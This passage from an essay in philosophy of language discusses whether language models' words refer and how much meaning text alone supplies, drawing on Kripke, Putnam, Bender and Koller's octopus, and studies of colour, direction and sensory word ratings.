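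Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state facts about the person under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. They take this to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

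The name "Marion Starlight" may not refer to Robespierre, since Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him. If the model would have given different answers when asked several times who Marion Starlight was, perhaps the name never stood for one person.

Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this difficulty by having the model name parts of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters. They propose this as a test and don't report results. Suppose a model draws three boxes, `[*] [o] [=]`, and names them Pim, Osk and Tavi. When someone asks which box is between the others, it answers "Osk", and when they ask for the picture without Osk, it draws `[*] [=]`. "Osk" seems to refer to the middle box, although neither the box nor the name for it existed a minute earlier.

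A defender of bibliotechnism has to find a person whose intentions give "Osk" its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers during training.** Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without such training could do the task well enough, too.
- **The model's makers.** A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers meant its numbers to stand for temperatures. But two teams might build identical models, one for conversation and one for measuring how probable sentences are. It would be strange if "Osk" referred to the box only when the first team's model wrote it.
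- **The user.** A random process might happen to generate the same request, and "Osk" would still seem to refer to the box.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but a reader can make equally good sense of words that the wind has blown into the sand.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names a model uses join human chains of communication, and argues that they instead get their meaning from what its makers intended when they designed it.

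A text-only system may also be able to refer to new things by combining old words in a description. A ticket that says "The holder of this ticket may enter" refers to a different person every night, though the machine that prints it has no thoughts about any of them. Kripke allowed people to introduce names by description, so "Osk" could be short for "the middle box in this picture", in which every word has an inherited meaning. This doesn't explain who decided that "Osk" should be short for that description.

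Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model did, because it intended the name for that box. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well. They claim only that anyone who gives this view some credence should become more confident that models have intentions. But the conversation about Osk could also be in Block's table, and crediting the table with intentions would predict its replies equally well. Someone who agrees with Block that the table has no thoughts therefore can't accept interpretationism in this simple form.

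### Training that rewards being right

Causal chains seem too common to explain on their own how a word refers to one thing in particular. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that flies usually trigger, but bees sometimes trigger too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent flies or bees, and the frog could never make a mistake. Many philosophers therefore also appeal to a history of selection. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state represents flies, and it is in error when a bee triggers it.

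In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to vectors, the lists of numbers inside a language model. They set two conditions for reference. First, the internal state must carry information about something in the world, which it can do indirectly because the world affects what people write. Second, training must have kept the state because carrying that information helped the model succeed.

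Suppose many websites wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia. A model trained only to predict text does well if it predicts that mistake on those sites. When a company then trains the model to give accurate answers, the company rewards only "Canberra". This training preserves an internal state that links Canberra with Australia's government because the link matches the facts about Australia, and not just how people write.

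But the reward depends on what the trainers believe. If they all shared Luke's mistake, they would reward the model for crediting Peano with Gödel's proof, and the surviving state would match their opinion. This limit of the account applies to people as well as machines, since a pupil whose teachers were all wrong would be in the same position.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough without such further training, especially in narrow areas like board games, where tracking the position helps to predict the next move. They also say that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Without the right training, a model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels. They contrast this with recent robots that learn from the success of their own movements, so that training selects their internal states for making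 things happen in the world.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (June 2026) accepts that models can inherit reference through language but argues that this inheritance explains too little. A chain of inherited reference may connect the word "Paris" with the city, but it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes the French capital from Paris, Texas, or links the Louvre to the right city. The paper argues that people's dealings with Paris leave patterns in what they write, and that training turns these patterns into numerical relations that affect every later answer. It calls the resulting set of distinctions, inferences and corrections a referential profile. On this view, inherited reference must be organised inside the model so that it guides what the model does.

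Luke's case is a problem if we treat this as a condition on reference, because he refers to Peano with hardly any profile. One could reply that Luke at least takes Peano to be a person who worked on logic, and that Luke would accept a correction. But if so little is enough for reference, we learn more from the profile about how well someone can use a name than about whether the name refers.

### Sorting the positions

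In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate using the distinction between inferential and referential abilities. He finds five positions and adds his own.

| Position | Does the model relate words to words? | Does it relate words to things? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it has only syntax | No | Searle, Landgrebe and Smith |
| 2 | Yes | No | Rapaport |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because its internal structure resembles the world's | Søgaard's earlier work |
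| 4 | Yes | Yes, through chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever, Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald, Koch |
| 5 | Yes | Only if it is a chatbot that has learned from human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, for both internal and external reasons | Søgaard |

Søgaard suspects that the first two positions hardly differ. Models are too small to have memorised all their training text, so they must make many of their inferences some other way. He also thinks that people who say models have "only syntax" really mean that models lack reference. His fifth row is a little too strict, because Coelho Mollo and Millière allow some reference without feedback.

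Against the fifth position, Søgaard imagines a model so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The files from before and after training are identical, but the position implies that only the later one has reference. If people copied both files and then copied the copies, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, which Søgaard finds absurd.

It sounds absurd to say that two identical systems could differ in understanding only because their histories differ. That is a good reason not to identify understanding with a certain kind of history, but it barely affects theories of reference. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in its history, and that doesn't sound absurd. If Putnam is right about Twin Earth, two identical speakers can refer to different liquids.

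The same is true of his complaint that the fourth position is too generous. A model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would also be causally connected to its training text. The position would fail as a theory of understanding, but as a theory of what words refer to, it is no stranger than saying that a photocopy of Shakespeare's name refers to Shakespeare.

Søgaard's second column of answers covers both reference and referential competence. A chain can give a word reference without giving anyone referential competence, since Luke couldn't have picked Peano out of a crowd. An internal structure that matched the world's might help a model recognise things if it had a camera, and how much of that structure a model can learn from text is a question for experiments. The third and fourth positions could therefore both be right, which is roughly what Søgaard concludes.

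### Tables, parrots and the porter

If Block's programmers wrote "Peano" in an entry of their table, the word refers to Peano when the machine prints it, just as it would in a book. This follows most directly from Lederman and Mahowald's account, because the machine copies what its programmers wrote. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the table has no reference of its own, because the table never learned anything. It also has no referential profile, because nothing links "Paris" in one entry with "Paris" in another.

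If a table had exactly the same entries by accident, it would have inherited no reference from any source. On any of these historical accounts, its words would therefore refer to nothing, like the ants' track, though it would hardly understand its replies any less than the table that had sources.

Suppose a parrot overhears Luke and repeats his sentence about Peano. On Kripke's account, the parrot doesn't refer to Peano, because it doesn't intend to use the name as Luke did. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, its words are probably meaningful in the way a recording is. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the answer depends on what the parrot has learned. If it gets a nut whenever it says "apple" in front of an apple, its brain may come to contain a state that is about apples, but its sentence about Peano is still just a copied sound.

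Most of these philosophers themselves separate reference from understanding. Lederman and Mahowald say that a system can produce meaningful words without understanding, as a photocopier does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content doesn't imply understanding language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it makes a model's statements true or false. If "Peano" referred to nobody when a model wrote it, the sentence about his proof wouldn't be a mistake.

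The Lisbon porter's notes can be mistaken in this way. Suppose his card says in Finnish that breakfast starts at seven, but the kitchen has moved it to eight. A guest who relies on his note will come down an hour early. The note is false, so its words mean something. The porter also satisfies Kripke's condition, since he intends the words to stand for whatever they stood for when his colleague wrote the card, but he still doesn't know which of them means "breakfast".

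## What can be learned about meaning from text alone

Even if a model's words refer to things because its training text did, the model might know no more about their meaning than the porter knows about "breakfast". How much of that meaning a system could learn from text is a separate question. Researchers argued about it on Twitter in 2018, and that argument, which Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) describes, grew into a widely discussed paper.

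In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Form is the marks, sounds or bytes that anyone can observe. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, and what the speaker communicates is about something outside language.

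### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

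In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often responded that way to similar messages. Later, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here because it can't connect the words with sticks or bears. A accepted its earlier replies only because she supplied their meaning herself.

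The story supports the claims that the octopus doesn't understand English and that its replies will eventually reveal this. To illustrate the second, Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models answer such questions sensibly. Many of them have also learned from pictures and from people's ratings of their answers, so their success isn't a clean test of what the octopus could learn from text alone, but it does make the bear a poor example of something only a speaker with eyes could discuss.

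Bender and Koller say more text wouldn't help the octopus, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of remarks and replies. They overlook general methods for working out replies, which language models must use because they couldn't store every reply.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the first claim is true by definition. If understanding means connecting forms with communicative intents, and the octopus has only forms, no experiment could show that it understands. The definition is reasonable, but it leaves out inferential competence. Bender and Koller's evidence is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, which is a failure of referential competence.

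Another of Bender and Koller's examples is a model that learns from Java programs without ever seeing what the programs do when they run. Critics pointed out that programmers also write tests. A test might set *x* to 3 and then assert that *x* equals 3, which is a clue to what the first instruction does. Bender and Koller accept this but say that someone would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. Ordinary text contains similar clues, since people tend to write things they think are true. A reader can learn from "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that the two descriptions refer to one animal.

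### What assertions can teach

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned the dispute about clues into a mathematical problem. They suppose that every expression has a value in each context where it is allowed, as "2+2" has the value four. A machine can use an *assertion query* to check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answer is always correct. A model gets far less help from real text, so if a machine can't learn something from these queries, a model that learns from assertions in text shouldn't be able to learn it either.

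A machine *emulates* the meaning of a language if it can use such queries to give each expression a representation that preserves sameness of value. This means that a second machine, which can't make queries, can use the representations of any two expressions to determine whether they have the same value in any context that allows both. The first machine has no advance information about the language except the class it belongs to.

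Suppose every expression has the same value in all the contexts that allow it, as in simple sums. The machine lists all possible strings, shortest first, beginning with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. To represent "2+2", it queries whether "2+2" has the same value as 0, then 1, and so on. The fifth answer is yes, so it represents "2+2" by the number 5. It also represents "3+1" by 5, but "2+3" by 6. The second machine only has to compare these numbers. The search always ends, because if the machine finds no earlier match, it reaches the expression it started with. Finitely many queries are therefore enough for each expression in any language of this kind.

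Suppose that a language contains a secret number, which may be infinite, and sentences of the form "*n* is less than the secret number". The machine must determine when such a sentence has the same value as "true". It queries 5, 80 and 1,000 and gets yes each time. These answers fit a secret number of 1,001, but they also fit an infinite one, so the machine will produce the same representations in both cases. Yet "1,001 is less than the secret number" is false in the first case and true in the second. Querying larger numbers doesn't help, because the secret number could always be one more than the largest number queried, so no finite series of queries works for every language in this class.

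The result depends on *n* having no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has a maximum, the machine can learn all it needs by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 queries. The second machine also can't make queries when a new context comes up. If it could, a single query about 1,001 would give it the answer.

Merrill and colleagues' theorem shows that finitely many assertions can leave a meaning open, much as finitely many sums leave open whether someone means addition or quus. It doesn't show that contact with the world would settle the meaning. Understanding the language in their proof requires a secret number, which they compare to a cryptographic key, and someone with eyes and hands wouldn't know it either.

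Merrill and colleagues say they haven't proved anything about natural languages. In their model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas in natural language, what "that" refers to often depends on what the speaker is looking at. Their model also allows no mistakes, although people who understand a language make many. Text may also contain useful information besides assertions. They expect natural language to be harder to learn than their artificial languages, but leave that for future work.

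### Reshuffling what words refer to

Even successful emulation gives the machine very little. It can determine that "2+2" and "3+1" have the same value, but not that the value is four. If each numeral stood for a different sheep in a field, and "+" were reinterpreted to match, the machine would give the same answers about which expressions are equal.

In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam made a general argument of this kind. Suppose a world contains only a dog, a cat and a mouse. The dog chases the cat and the cat chases the mouse. The language has three names, Rex, Tib and Pip, and one verb. We can interpret it in the ordinary way or reshuffle the animals:

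| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rex | the dog | the cat |
| Tib | the cat | the mouse |
| Pip | the mouse | the dog |
| "chases" is true of | dog and cat, cat and mouse | cat and mouse, mouse and dog |

"Rex chases Tib" is true on both interpretations. On the second, it is about the cat and the mouse, one of the pairs that "chases" now covers. "Pip chases Rex" is false on both. Because we reshuffled the verb along with the names, every sentence keeps its truth value, however many we write. Three animals allow six such interpretations, and ten allow 3,628,800.

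Even a very long text does not have only one interpretation, contrary to McCarthy's suggestion. A longer text can rule out interpretations that make some of its sentences false, but consistently reassigning words to different things never makes any of them false. Relations among words can therefore determine the structure of a world without determining which thing has which place in that structure.

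David Lewis replied in 1984 that some interpretations are better candidates than others, regardless of what the speaker does. On his view, chasing is a better candidate than the reshuffled relation because it is a real relation between animals and not just a list of pairs. Anyone who finds this distinction too mysterious needs something outside the text to rule out the reshuffled relation.

### How many fixed points are enough?

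If someone points at the dog and says "Rex", two interpretations remain. If they also point at the cat and say "Tib", only one does. We would have to point at nearly everything this way, so fixing the meaning of a relation word is much more efficient. Once we know that "chases" means chasing, we don't have to point at any of the animals. Rex must be the dog, because only the dog chases something without being chased.

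Compass directions require a little more information. There are 40,320 ways to match eight direction words with eight directions. If we know which words stand for neighbouring directions, only 16 remain, because turning the compass or flipping it over keeps the same neighbours. Fixing "north" leaves two, because east and west could still be swapped. Fixing "east" as well leaves one. A few fixed points can therefore remove the ambiguity if we already know what some of the relations are and the pattern isn't too symmetrical.

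Putnam replied to the idea that causes fix what words refer to. If we add a sentence saying that the dog causes people's uses of "Rex", he argued, we can reinterpret "causes" as well. That is a good argument against anyone who hopes to solve the problem by adding sentences. But when a child hears "Rex" while a dog licks her hand, the connection between the dog and the word exists without anyone describing it, so there is no added sentence to reinterpret.

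### Colours and directions in language models

To test how much of the pattern of similarities among colours models pick up from text, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared 18 common colour words in three text-only models with the colours themselves. They placed the colours in a space where distances match how different the colours look to people. They then put each word into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and measured how similar the models' internal numbers were for each pair of words.

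In a model called BERT, the words closest to "violet" included "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the furthest included "olive" and "black", as in the colour space. The overall match was modest, with a rank correlation of up to 0.24. At 0.24, if we choose two pairs of colours, the pair that is more alike in BERT is also more alike in the colour space about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant. But fastText, a simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23, so a simpler model can find about as much of the pattern.

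In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could use such a pattern to name things. Besides the colour test that Yetman discusses, they gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, whose position stood for a direction. For example, a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". In one version, they gave GPT-3 examples of every direction, and it had to name the directions in new grids. In another, the examples covered only part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and GPT-3 had to name the remaining directions.

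They used the same controls as in the colour test, rotating the compass or pairing words with positions at random. These are the percentages of first answers that were right:

| Task | True world | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar directions, new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| New directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| New colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Random guessing would score about 13 per cent on the eight direction words and almost nothing on the 367 colour names. Rotation again made little difference, so memorised pairs can't explain the results for directions either. Smaller models did little better than chance on directions. GPT-3's mistakes were also often close to the right answer. The average distance between the colour it named and the right one was 96, compared with 175 for colour names chosen at random.

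In principle, north and east should have been enough to work out all the other directions, but GPT-3 got most of them wrong, so it had only part of the pattern or used it badly. The "real" colours and directions were also represented as numbers in text. Patel and Pavlick accept that turning something like a camera image into text may lose too much information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study in which simple mappings could line up the representations of 12 language models with those of 14 models trained only on images. The match improved as the models grew. Given enough matched pairs to establish the mapping, a text-only model's representations could thus be connected to things in the world through an image model.

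Matched pairs may not even be necessary. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* compared similarity ratings for 93 colours from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. The alignment method looks for the best match between two tables of similarities without using the colours' labels. It can work only if the pattern of similarities is irregular enough that few other matches fit about as well.

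More recent results are often harder to interpret because the models were also trained on images. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, found that GPT-4's ratings of how well 71 colours went with various concepts correlated strongly with people's. GPT-4 is one of these models, so we can't tell from this what it would have learned from text alone.

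### What a flower smells like

Colours and directions have unusually tidy patterns. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers about 4,400 words of all kinds. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate the words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered movements of parts of the body.

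At first the models tended to answer that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked them what humans experience. They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on non-sensory scales (four models on seven scales), they found no evidence that the model agreed less well. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of the 20 movement comparisons, and all six involved GPT-4.

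The gap remained when they allowed for how concrete or abstract the words were. They also checked several ratings against other sets of human ratings, with mostly similar results. They suggest that people may rarely write about the movements involved in using things, or that learning about movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, text that described movements more fully might narrow the gap.

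GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales related to sight, and how strongly each scale related to sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in that advantage. For Gemini's advantage over PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help, but the models also differed in other, undisclosed ways. The researchers add that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4, so images may not be what made the difference.

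*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which used the same human ratings, also found that models agreed with people much less about the senses than about other features. Models that could take pictures as input, including GPT-4o, did no better than the rest on the scale for sight. The weakness on sensory ratings therefore looks well supported for these models, but it is uncertain whether adding pictures helps.

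A rating is also only text. A model that gives "flower" the right score for smell captures some information about how people experience flowers, but may be unable to recognise one by its scent.

### Colour words without sight

The philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn that marigolds are "yellow" without really understanding colour. They might think "yellow" described the flower's texture.

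Research with people born blind suggests that he underestimated them. The US National Eye Institute (2021) describes work at Johns Hopkins University in which blind participants, like sighted people, understood why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. According to *Consensus Paper* (2023), which reviews research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people think of colours as forming a circle. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults judge similarities between words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically.

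Their knowledge does have gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reviews an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but unlike sighted participants, they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

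Language probably provides much of this knowledge. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* tested blind and sighted people on a task in which they decided whether a string of letters or sounds was a word. The blind group responded faster to words with many close neighbours in the statistics of text, which suggests that they rely more on how words occur together.

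People born blind can reason about red, compare it with orange and explain why ripe tomatoes are red, though they have never been able to pick out a red thing by looking. This suggests that someone can learn to reason with a word without ever learning to apply it by sight. Patients who lose the ability to name what they see are weaker evidence for this, because they learned their words with working eyes.

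But blind people aren't text-only learners. They can hold a banana, smell it and eat it while someone tells them it is yellow, so they already have fixed points for "banana", "ripe" and "skin". Their example is evidence that people can do without one sense for many purposes, but not that anyone could do without all of them.

### Thinking without any senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a being could think without ever having been able to sense anything. This being, which he calls a pure thinker, can't form mental images, but it might think that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. It would be different from a human, who would very probably never learn to think without any senses, though no one is known to have grown up that way.

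Chalmers offers this argument:

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.
3. None of the theories that connect thought with the senses, the body or the environment gives us such a reason.
4. Therefore thought doesn't require senses.

To support the third step, he separates strong and weak versions of those theories. Some concepts, such as red, plausibly depend on the senses, but it is much less plausible that "two" does. Putnam's arguments show that thinking about water requires some connection with water, but not that every thought requires a connection with something outside the thinker.

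A pure thinker could think "I exist" or "Something causes my thoughts", and could form scientific hypotheses about quantities related by laws. But it couldn't fully grasp "red" or "loud", and it couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it with him.

Chalmers then adds the ability to send and receive language. After receiving enough sentences about Obama, the being could think about him, because the sentences would connect it to him through other people. It could also use "red" knowledgeably, but it wouldn't know what red looks like. It would be like Mary, a colour scientist in a philosophical thought experiment who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black and white room.

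Someone who thinks all meaning begins with the senses can reject the first step and say that we are only imagining symbols moving around inside a system and calling them thoughts. Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive, but anyone who thinks a lack of senses is enough to rule out machine thought still has to explain why arithmetic would need eyes and ears.

The argument shows less about learning. Chalmers's historical example comes from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man floating in the air, unable to see or feel anything. The man comes into existence fully developed, with his concepts already in place. Even if such a being is possible, it doesn't follow that a system starting with no concepts could get them from text. Chalmers says he is rebutting one argument against thought in language models, not arguing that they think.

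### Which parts of competence text supplies

A learner can gain much inferential competence from text, even with words for things it has never perceived. Language models learn which colours are alike and which words people find exciting or unpleasant, and blind people learn why bananas share a colour. The senses add less to purely verbal tasks than one might expect. Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without pictures got very similar results on written exams.

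Nobody has shown that text alone supplies referential competence. A system that has received only text has no sensory input in which to find a coconut, but it can learn a pattern that makes coconuts easier to find once it has a camera and some examples. Chalmers mentions research suggesting that a text-only model's representations need only brief further training before a robot can use them to act. If that is right, text provides much of the preparation a system needs to recognise and handle things, but the further training still has to connect the pattern with those things.

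Text probably prepares a learner better for some words than for others. It seems to help most where the relations are regular and people often write about them, as with colours, and least with movements that people make without describing them. If someone lowered a few labelled photographs to the octopus, it might soon pick out the rope and the coconut, but it would probably also have to practise tying knots to build the catapult.
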